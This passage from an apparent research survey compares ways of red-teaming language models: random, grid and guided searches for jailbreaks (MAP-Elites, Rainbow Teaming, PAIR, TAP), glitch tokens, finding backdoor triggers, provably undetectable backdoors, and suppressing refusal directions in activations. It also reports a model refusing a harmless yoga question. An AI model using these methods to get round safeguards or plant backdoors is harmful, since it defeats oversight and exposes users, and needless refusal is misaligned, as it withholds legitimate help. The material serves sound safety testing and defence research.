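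*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which introduced the 363 scenarios that Ford and colleagues later translated, also indicates how much labels leave out. Its statistical model of attack success included the attack strategy, type of harm, method of delivery, presence of an image and model under attack. Even after accounting for these, prompts differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.92 on the log-odds scale. If a typical prompt succeeds 20% of the time, one a standard deviation more effective succeeds 63% of the time, and one a standard deviation less effective 4%. The prompts differed in what they requested as well as in wording, so wording explains only part of the spread.

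A full grid over labels is therefore a sample of prompts, with one draw per cell. A team can write a new wording at random for each cell instead of reusing one template. If the cells have equal shares of the prompt distribution and the team draws the wordings from that distribution, this is proportional sampling, which is guaranteed to do no worse than random testing.

### What a covering set misses

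When a full grid has too many combinations to run, software testers would use a smaller set called a covering array. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran every combination first so they could measure what such a set misses. They tested ordinary question answering about pictures, not jailbreaks, on four open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. For each of 1,500 questions, they applied five kinds of damage to the image, such as blur, and five kinds to the text, such as typos, each at four strengths. This gave 20 damaged images, 20 damaged texts and 20 × 20 = 400 joint tests per question.

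In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or some letters in the question looked like scanning errors, but it answered "Brown" when both happened together.

Wan and Wang then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 single tests. The two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions, but Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one joint test on 29% of the questions, and Qwen3-VL did so on 26%. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran the tests again.

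They compared several ways of choosing 25 joint tests. The figures are the shares of the vulnerable questions that each method found.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Where three other models had failed most often | 80% | 80% |

The covering array has four variables: the kind and strength of damage to the image, and the kind and strength of damage to the text. It beat random testing but missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions. By calculation, about 16% of the questions that passed the array for Qwen2.5-VL and 13% of those that passed for Qwen3-VL would fail some other joint test.

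The array contains every pair of values, so it catches any failure that needs only two, such as blur combined with keyboard slips, whatever their strengths. The failures it missed must have depended on at least three of the four variables. This is plausible because each strength is a separate random edit. A stronger setting may change different letters from a weaker one, so the model can fail at the weaker setting and pass at the stronger one.

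Testing guided by results from other models worked best, finding more than 1.8 times as many vulnerable questions as random testing. Spacing tests evenly can improve the chance of a hit by a factor of at most 1.58, so the rest of the gain must come from knowing where failures tend to lie. Getting that knowledge required between 327,000 and 420,000 calls to the other models, though a company that had already tested earlier models could reuse its results.

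Testing the strongest damage first needed no earlier results and still beat all 64 covering arrays that Wan and Wang tried. Many jailbreak attributes, including framing and topic, have no comparable order of strength, so a team would need earlier results to know which values to try first.

### Predicting many changes from one or two

A team could also try to predict the results of combinations it hasn't run. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this and tests it on four image tasks and one language task. The method applies changes such as blur or typing errors to a set of inputs, alone and in pairs, and records how often the model is still correct. It then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate accuracy under three or four changes at once.

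If the changes acted independently, a model that is correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be correct 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. The random forest can also learn from pairs that depart from this multiplication rule.

Three changes at six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. Only the 91 with at most two changes need testing, which cuts the number of model runs by 58%. Stopping each test once its result had settled increased the reduction to as much as 83%. Arif and colleagues report an average error of less than 7% for groups of combinations, though the error reached 11 percentage points in one group containing only untested three-way combinations. Training on the simplest combinations first gave better predictions than training on the same number chosen at random.

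The method wouldn't reduce the 400 joint tests in *M3-Test*, because each combines exactly two changes and Arif and colleagues run all pairs. It also predicts accuracy across many inputs, not which input will fail. A prediction error of a few percentage points is acceptable when accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, but it is many times larger than a failure rate of one in a thousand.

When a failure needs three changes together, every test with one or two changes passes, so the random forest learns only from passes and predicts that the three-change test will pass too. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can misjudge such cases and recommend running some three-way tests when a tester suspects them. They also exclude attacks that an algorithm optimizes against a particular model, because these have no meaningful severity levels to predict from.

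## A 625-cell map of failures: random prompts against guided search

The makers of the benchmarks in the previous section start with a table of attributes and write prompts to fit its cells. A team can also write the prompts first and then check which cells they fall into. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts this way onto a grid of 25 × 25 = 625 cells. With 15,000 queries to Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, random prompts filled 5.28% of the cells, and a guided search called MAP-Elites filled 63.04%. The random prompts were far from uniform over the grid, so the experiment did not test the kind of random search that Bergstra and Bengio recommended.

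One axis of the grid measures how indirect a prompt is, from a plain request (0) to a metaphor or hypothetical (1). The other measures how much authority the prompt claims, from none (0) to that of an administrator or expert (1). A language model scores each prompt on both axes to place it on the map.

Two more models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge the target's answer. They score it from 0 to 1 in each of ten categories of harm, and the highest of the ten becomes the prompt's harm score. Each cell keeps only the prompt with the highest harm score so far and counts as a failure if that score is above 0.5.

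### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced the algorithm in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* to find the best solution of each kind, such as the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. The algorithm has five steps.

1. The user chooses a score to maximize and a few features of interest, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals are the cells of the map.
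2. The program generates some random solutions, measures the features and score of each, and puts it in the matching cell. If two solutions belong in the same cell, the better one stays.
3. The program picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution in it.
4. It measures the copy's features and score. If the copy's cell is empty, or holds a solution with a lower score, the copy goes in. Otherwise the program discards it.
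5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

MAP-Elites reaches unusual cells by way of less unusual ones. If nearly all random solutions land near the middle of the map, a random draw will almost never land in a corner. But a changed copy of a solution halfway to the corner may land a little closer to it, and a changed copy of that one may land closer still. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most solutions came from a parent in the same region of the map. When they traced four solutions back through all their ancestors, though, the lineages often passed through many regions. Random sampling filled fewer cells than MAP-Elites but more than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which selects only for the highest score and tends to keep copying its current best solutions.

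MAP-Elites is a form of adaptive search, but the ceiling of nv need not limit it, because each test returns more than pass or fail. Two refusals can receive different harm scores, and even when an answer is harmless, the program can use the prompt's position on the map to move away from places it has already tried.

Mouret and Clune also say that their algorithm is unnecessary if the user can move directly from cell to cell, because going through all the cells is simpler. This is impossible for many robots. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), 36 numbers control how a six-legged robot walks, and the features are the share of time each leg spends on the ground. The user has to simulate a gait to find out which cell it belongs to. Prompts are different because a person or a language model can try to write one for a given cell.

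### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming. Its map crosses ten categories of risk with ten attack styles. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a target cell, favouring cells where the best prompt so far is weak. A language model then rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell. The program discards about 24% of the rewritten prompts because they are too similar to the original. The target model answers each remaining prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer.

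After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. This figure is the share of cells with a working prompt after a long search, so it gives little information about the failure rate v.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the stored prompts to train Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse. The retrained model failed on only 0.3% of 300 held-out prompts from earlier runs. But a new Rainbow Teaming run against it ended with working prompts in 39% of the cells, so the old prompts were a poor guide to what an attacker could still find.

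Reusing earlier prompts helped Rainbow Teaming mostly with making attacks work. It helped only slightly with reaching cells because Rainbow Teaming, unlike the original MAP-Elites, chooses the cell before writing the prompt. In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues looked for trivia questions that a model would get wrong, on a map of topics, question words and lengths. The full method filled 97% of the cells, while a version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%, with gaps mainly among the short questions. The average quality of the stored questions differed more, at 0.91 against 0.79 on a scale where higher is better. The version without stored prompts also had a lower success rate in the safety experiment.

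### What the results imply

Munshi and colleagues gave every method about 15,000 queries per model. Besides random prompts and MAP-Elites, they tried PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly refines a prompt, and TAP, which explores several refinements at once and drops the unpromising ones. The cell counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Target model | Method | Cells filled (of 625) | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells |
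|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Random prompts | 33 | 30 | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | TAP | 261 | 255 | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 384 | 291 | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Random prompts | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TAP | 160 | 68 | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PAIR | 395 | 73 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 | 64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | Random prompts | 31 | 0 | 0% |
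| GPT-5-Mini | TAP | 188 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | PAIR | 366 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | MAP-Elites | 452 | 0 | 0% |

The table leaves out a fifth method, GCG, because its published figures for Llama-3-8B can't be right. They list 173 failing cells but only 45 filled ones.

On Llama-3-8B, random prompts found failures in 30 cells and MAP-Elites in 370, almost entirely because MAP-Elites reached more cells. Random prompts found a failure in 91% of the cells they reached, and MAP-Elites in 94%.

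A random prompt may still have been less likely to cause a failure than a guided one. With 15,000 prompts in 33 cells, random search made an average of 455 attempts per cell, while MAP-Elites made about 38. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of causing a failure, 455 attempts would produce at least one 90% of the time, and 38 attempts only 17% of the time. The map keeps only the best prompt in each cell, so it can't show how often the others caused failures. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later version of Rainbow Teaming, keeps every prompt that scores well enough, but it also drops the unsuccessful ones.

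The number of filled cells is also hard to interpret. Random prompts filled 33 cells for Llama-3-8B, 31 for GPT-5-Mini and only five for GPT-OSS-20B. A prompt's position depends only on its text, so the same random prompts should fill the same cells whichever model answers them. Either the prompts differed greatly from run to run, or the counts leave out some of the harmless answers, which would make the failing shares in the table too high.

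The same reasoning applies to the guided search. MAP-Elites filled almost twice as many cells for GPT-5-Mini as for GPT-OSS-20B, and Munshi and colleagues take this as a hint that GPT-OSS-20B responds to prompts in a more complex way. But if a prompt's position depends only on its text, sending GPT-OSS-20B the 452 prompts stored for GPT-5-Mini would fill 452 cells with 452 queries, while the guided search filled just over half as many with 15,000.

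MAP-Elites had another advantage in reaching cells because half of its changes were attempts to move a prompt along one of the map's two axes. However, PAIR, which has no map, filled almost as many cells for Llama-3-8B and far more for GPT-OSS-20B, so repeatedly rewriting prompts seems to spread them widely even without one. MAP-Elites was better at finding failures, with twice as many failing cells as PAIR on GPT-OSS-20B.

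MAP-Elites also beat random search outside jailbreaking. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) compared the two on prompts for ordinary tasks, mapped by features such as the number of examples in the prompt. MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the map with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, and random search did so in six.

### Random prompts and uniform draws

The equivalent on this map of the random search of 2012 would be to choose one of the 625 cells at random and write a prompt to fit it. Munshi and colleagues describe their baseline only as "randomly generated prompts", without saying how the prompts are distributed over the two axes.

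If each random prompt were equally likely to land in any cell, 34 prompts would fill 33 cells on average, and about 620 would fill 394, as many as MAP-Elites filled with its whole budget. It would take about 4,400 to fill all 625. The 15,000 random prompts must therefore have been concentrated in a small part of the map. A language model given no instructions about indirectness or authority probably writes most of its prompts in a similar way.

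In practice, some cells may be impossible to fill, and a prompt won't always land in the cell its writer intended. But even if only one prompt in ten reached its intended cell and the rest landed in cells that were already full, about 6,200 prompts, less than half of the budget, would be enough to match MAP-Elites. Munshi and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their experiment doesn't show whether guided search is better than uniform draws over the same two attributes.

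*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Its random search picks a combination of attributes at random, such as a harm category, a level of politeness and a kind of typing error, and a language model writes a prompt to match. The paper compares this method with an evolutionary search that recombines the attributes of successful prompts, and with two versions of that search that also reward variety. Each method had two hours per run.

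In safety tests on six models, random search found an average of 77 failures per run, and the basic guided search found 207. To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into types and took equal-sized samples of failures from each method. The random samples contained 65% of the types, compared with 50% for the basic guided search and 58% and 60% for the two varied versions. Random search covered the widest range here, although it had covered little of the map in *Manifold of Failure*.

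Equal samples allow a fair comparison of how varied each method's failures typically are, but they discard most of what guided search found. With all its failures included, guided search might have matched or exceeded random search in the number of types. In tests of a navigation assistant built on public data, random search's samples also contained fewer of the types than those of one of the varied versions, 82% against 86%.

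Sorokin and colleagues also ran a covering array for combinations of four attributes. In the safety tests, it found 83 failures per run and 61% of the types, about the same as random search. Given the same list of attributes, switching between these two designs mattered much less than switching from either one to a search that learns from its results.

The choice of distribution matters for robots too. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested three models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Their search varied 25 numbers in a simulated scene, including the positions of the objects, camera and light. They wanted scenes in which a robot succeeded only some of the time, because they could train the model on those successes.

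Two kinds of random search drew values for the same 25 variables. One stayed close to the standard scene and caused few failures in the two stronger models. The other drew uniformly from each variable's whole valid range, and many of its scenes were so strange that the robot failed every time. Out of 800 scenes, each with four attempts, uniform draws gave an average of 179 useful scenes for the strongest model, 29 for the next and none for the weakest.

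A red team faces a similar choice. The prompts a language model ordinarily writes may resemble those of typical users, so the team can use them to estimate how often those users will encounter a failure. Sampling attributes uniformly is better for finding unusual failures, but the resulting failure rate depends on which attributes and values the team lists.

### Bands and patchwork

The maps also provide evidence on whether failures have low effective dimensionality. Munshi and colleagues found horizontal bands for all three models, which are narrow ranges of claimed authority where the harm score changed abruptly at many levels of indirectness. Llama-3-8B, for example, had thin bands of lower scores at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. They conclude that models have thresholds for recognizing authority.

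The 2012 argument would apply to this map if authority were the only coordinate that mattered, but the evidence for the bands is thin. Only 24 of the 394 filled cells for Llama-3-8B were safe. Another 231 cells, or 37% of the map, are empty, and the contour lines that show the bands most clearly cross them.

The bands could also come from the measurement. A language model that rates authority from 0 to 1 may give round numbers more often, so some rows of the grid would receive far fewer prompts than others. Because each cell keeps only its highest score, a row with few attempts would look safer than its neighbours even if authority made no difference. Counting the attempts in each cell would show whether this had happened.

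GPT-OSS-20B's map has some bands too, but it is mainly a patchwork. Failing cells cluster where prompts are direct and claim little authority, and along the edge where they claim the most. Safe and failing cells are mixed together, so a small move on the map can change the result. Because both coordinates matter here, a grid is about as likely as random draws to hit a given failing cell. Adaptive search also loses some of its advantage, because a failure is a less reliable sign of others nearby.

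However, two prompts in neighbouring cells may have little in common. The starting prompts covered a wide range of harms, but the map has no axis for subject, so one cell could hold a request about fraud and the next a request about medical advice. The model's answers also vary by chance, because Munshi and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.7. Some of the patchwork may therefore come from subject or chance rather than from small changes in indirectness or authority.

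Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form continuous regions instead of isolated points. The Llama-3-8B map supports this only weakly, because 94% of its filled cells fail, and most failing cells would therefore have failing neighbours in any arrangement. A better test would be whether cells next to a failure on the GPT-OSS-20B map fail more often than the overall 64%.

Munshi and colleagues explicitly assume from the start that a continuous space with few dimensions can describe a model's behaviour, and they chose the map's two axes themselves. A map with two axes can't show that a third property matters. They partly acknowledge this when they write that the true space of failures probably has more dimensions. Some later work avoids choosing axes. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by how similar their texts are and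 lets the groups change during the search.

### No failures on GPT-5-Mini

None of the methods found a failure on GPT-5-Mini. MAP-Elites filled 452 cells, more than it did for either of the other models, but no harm score exceeded 0.50. The filled cells averaged 0.47, so most of them were just below the threshold.

A ceiling at exactly 0.50 may reflect the scoring more than the model. With two judges, for instance, an average of 0.50 could mean that one judge rated an answer entirely harmful and the other rated it entirely harmless. Munshi and colleagues call checks by human raters an important next step. Without those checks, it is unclear whether GPT-5-Mini gave hundreds of harmless answers or hundreds of borderline ones.

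If 15,000 independent random prompts produce no failures and the verdicts are right, the failure rate for that prompt distribution is below one in 5,000, with 95% confidence. The guided searches don't support such a bound because each prompt depends on earlier ones.

A failure rate below one in 5,000 doesn't rule out failures too rare for 15,000 random prompts to find. The harm score on GPT-5-Mini was almost the same everywhere, so it gave guided search little direction towards such failures. On Llama-3-8B, failures were so common that even random prompts found them in 30 cells. The experiment therefore compares the methods where failures are easy to find, and doesn't show which method would find a rare failure first.

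## Failures tied to one token or one secret phrase

In early 2023, when users asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". The string is a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes how Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found it and more than a hundred other "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that make a model behave oddly.

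The researchers found the first of these tokens by accident. They were grouping tokens by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, and the same strange strings kept turning up near the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. To find the rest, they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it failed on a few thousand. They then gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. About 133 of these were "truly weird", with replies that stalled, named something unrelated or insulted the user. The others caused milder confusion, such as "physics" in reply to "ysics".

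The probable cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that a string gets its own token if it is common in the vocabulary text. If the model then rarely encounters that token in training, it never learns a useful embedding for it.

### One bad token in 100,000

Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, exactly one of them is bad, and a single test of that token always exposes it. A team that goes through the list without repeats has an n/100,000 chance of finding the bad token within n tests, so it reaches 99% after 99,000 tests. By the formula for random search, drawing tokens with replacement takes about 460,000 tests to reach 99%, and the chance after 99,000 tests is only 63%.

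Listing tokens is a grid search over one variable. Unlike the grid in the nine-trial picture, it wastes no tests on an irrelevant second variable. Random search does worse only because it repeats some tokens, and with a budget of 1,000 tests, repeats are so uncommon that both methods have about a 1% chance of finding the failure.

The difference is larger for a team that wants to find every bad token. OLMo, a model discussed below, has 191 bad tokens among 49,575 testable ones. Testing each token once finds them all, while the same number of random draws misses about 70. Finding all 191 by random draws would take about 289,000 tests on average.

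All of this assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't matter. If a token caused a failure in only one of ten wordings, testing every combination of token and wording would take a million tests, and a team with a smaller budget would again have to choose which combinations to skip.

### Using the weights to shorten the list

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used the model's weights to look for under-trained tokens. Many training procedures shrink embeddings slightly at every step. Tokens that occur in the training text also receive updates that keep their embeddings large, but the embedding of a token that never occurs drifts towards zero. An embedding close to zero therefore suggests that its token is under-trained, and researchers can measure this without prompting the model.

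Some models use the same embeddings for reading and writing tokens. For these, Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens they knew to be unused, which gives a vector u, and measured how far each token's embedding a points away from it:

1 − (a · u) / (|a| |u|).

The result is 0 when both vectors point the same way, and a low value suggests that a token is under-trained. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that lead a model to repeat a normal token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

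Running this test on every token in OLMo's vocabulary found 191 failing tokens. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens found 175 of them, or 92%, with 2% of the tests. A random sample of 993 would contain about four. Using the signal to choose tokens therefore found about 46 times as many failures per test, a far larger gain than even spacing could bring.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
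|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.01% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

GPT-NeoX and GPT-J have vocabularies of almost the same size, but GPT-J has twenty times as many confirmed bad tokens. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the model's own training data, while GPT-J inherited its vocabulary from GPT-2. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens were bad, so there are probably many more beyond the 2% cut-off.

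Commercial models often have public vocabularies even though their weights are usually secret. Land and Bartolo took bad tokens from open models that share a vocabulary with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space and used this to build a detector. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses adaptive search. It measures how uncertain the model is when it has to repeat a token, estimates this uncertainty for the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, and tests the eight with the highest estimates. It then repeats the process from the most uncertain of those eight. Across ten models, it found an average of 612 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 tests, about 10% more than earlier methods, and another 368 in the next 1,000.

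Testing every token is still practical. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, the largest of which has 262,144 entries. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one of the three tests. Counting all of these as glitch tokens is a much looser definition than Land and Bartolo's. It gives 22,026 for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 for Llama3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. At such rates, a handful of random draws would find a first failure, so the reason to test every token is to get a complete list.

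Glitch tokens also affect safety. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time. The rate fell to 6.1% when the models received the same text with the glitch tokens split into ordinary ones.

### A trigger of three tokens

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is one of 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possibilities. At a thousand tests a second, testing them all would take about 32,000 years, and random draws would need 4.6 times as long for a 99% chance of finding the trigger. With a million tests, either grid or random search has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. That equals the ceiling of nv, so no other fixed design can do better.

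A team could put many sequences into each prompt, much as one test in a covering array checks many combinations. A 1,000-token prompt contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences. This might work, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. The search would still take about 10¹² prompts, or 32 years at the same speed, and the model would have to read at least 10¹⁵ tokens.

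### Traces of planted triggers

Researchers have nevertheless recovered triggers of this length and longer, because training a model to respond to a trigger usually changes more than its response to that exact phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often writes out some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings, finds recurring strings, and checks which of them change the model's internal activity and its answers to ordinary questions.

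It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed reply to a trigger, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. One trigger was five tokens long, which would make it one of 10²⁵ possible sequences with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But in the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and a team could find that token by going through the vocabulary once. If two tokens were necessary, the team would have ten billion ordered pairs to try. Models differed widely in how they responded to partial triggers. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible.

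*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words entirely different from the intended trigger could also set off the planted behaviour. The failure rate of a backdoored model may therefore be far higher than the length of the intended trigger suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could reduce this rate by training the model further to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

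A prompt can also be informative without setting off the behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for new prompts on which the two still differed. On eight models with planted backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that only resembled the trigger scored 0.5 to 33 above.

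An auditor would quickly find the right subject from a score of 33 but could not easily tell a score of 0.5 from those of ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to triggers in the test pool, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is more plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter than for an arbitrary string. When they ran the Microsoft scanner's memory test on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorization, so a model can lack one kind of trace and still have another.

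Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the hidden behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They considered only triggers that carry meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other results help only after someone has found triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted harmless triggers that made models switch from English to French or German, then used the models' internal features to tell triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But it found those features by comparing the two kinds of prompt.

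*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more general result for backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn it by repeating the training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The proof assumes that the defender has the examples, but Kaneko notes that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by keeping triggers sparse. Obtaining them is the problem facing a team that hasn't yet seen its first failure.

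### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes any method a red team could realistically use on a large model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key with which it can alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves it. The bank's tests show nothing wrong.

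The proofs depend on what the tester can see, and each assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem.

- If the tester can only submit inputs and read the results, a backdoor can exist in any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). The assumption is that nobody without the secret key can forge a digital signature. Even with the original program for comparison, the tester can't find a single input on which the two differ.
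- If the tester can also read all the weights and the training data, the proof covers classifiers built on random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen waves. The assumption is the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of telling random numbers from numbers that follow a hidden wave with a little noise. This follows if certain problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case.
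- A similar proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer of random units. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. That in turn rests on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random network.

The last assumption is awkward for the 2012 argument. Bergstra and Bengio could identify the few settings that mattered because each one visibly affected their networks' accuracy. Sparse PCA also has only a few variables that matter, but the problem is hard because nobody can efficiently work out which ones they are.

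Distance between inputs also doesn't help testers find the failures these backdoors cause. Every ordinary input has a failing input very close to it, yet failing inputs make up a vanishingly small share of all inputs. Spreading tests evenly therefore doesn't help, and neither does following a graded score, because any efficient search that found a failure would break the assumption behind the proof.

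The theorems rest on assumptions nobody has proved, and the results for testers who can read the weights apply to much simpler models than today's language models. Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict them, because in the constructions that hide from a tester with full access, the secret enters through the random numbers used in training, not through labels. The theorems also concern a trainer who sets out to hide something, whereas glitch tokens arise by accident, and the same lack of training that makes them fail leaves a mark on their embeddings. An ordinary jailbreak may leave traces too, since nobody designed it to be untraceable.

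A clean test result doesn't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding one, such as requiring proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with genuinely random numbers. Another defence is to add random noise to every input, which can stop the attacker's small changes from triggering the backdoor. But the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

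## Refusal inside the model: few directions, but not few input coordinates

Land and Bartolo found glitch tokens by examining numbers inside a model instead of waiting for strange answers. Refusal also shows up as a simple pattern inside a model. If most jailbreaks work by changing that pattern, they might have low effective dimensionality after all, but in the model's internal variables rather than in the tokens of a prompt or the attributes in a red team's table.

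### One direction in 13 models

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer, or stage of processing. These numbers are its activations. The list has 1,536 entries in the Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 in the one with 14 billion. A direction is a set of weights, one per entry. The position of a list x along a direction r is the weighted sum

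r · x = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_Dx_D,

where D is the number of entries.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared the activations for harmful and harmless instructions and selected one direction that separated them. Suppressing activity along that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and increasing it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

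The text of the prompt still made a large difference when the direction was suppressed. On another benchmark, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests with its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) and 62.9% without it.

Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the direction represents, which could be harm or danger as well as refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction in 2025. A model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppressed refusal.

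### Several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they looked for cones, which are sets of directions made by mixing a few basic directions in amounts of zero or more. They drew 256 directions from each cone and measured how strongly each affected refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, the weakest directions in a cone lost much of their effect as its dimension grew, especially in small models, so the count of five depends on how weak an effect still qualifies.

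Two directions at right angles can still influence each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one, activity along the other also changed at later layers. They therefore searched for directions that barely affected each other at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing four of these together had more effect than suppressing the single direction found by the 2024 method.

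In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) measured how much of the Qwen 3 family's refusal behavior a few directions account for. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | No change | One direction suppressed | Three suppressed | Five suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
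| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
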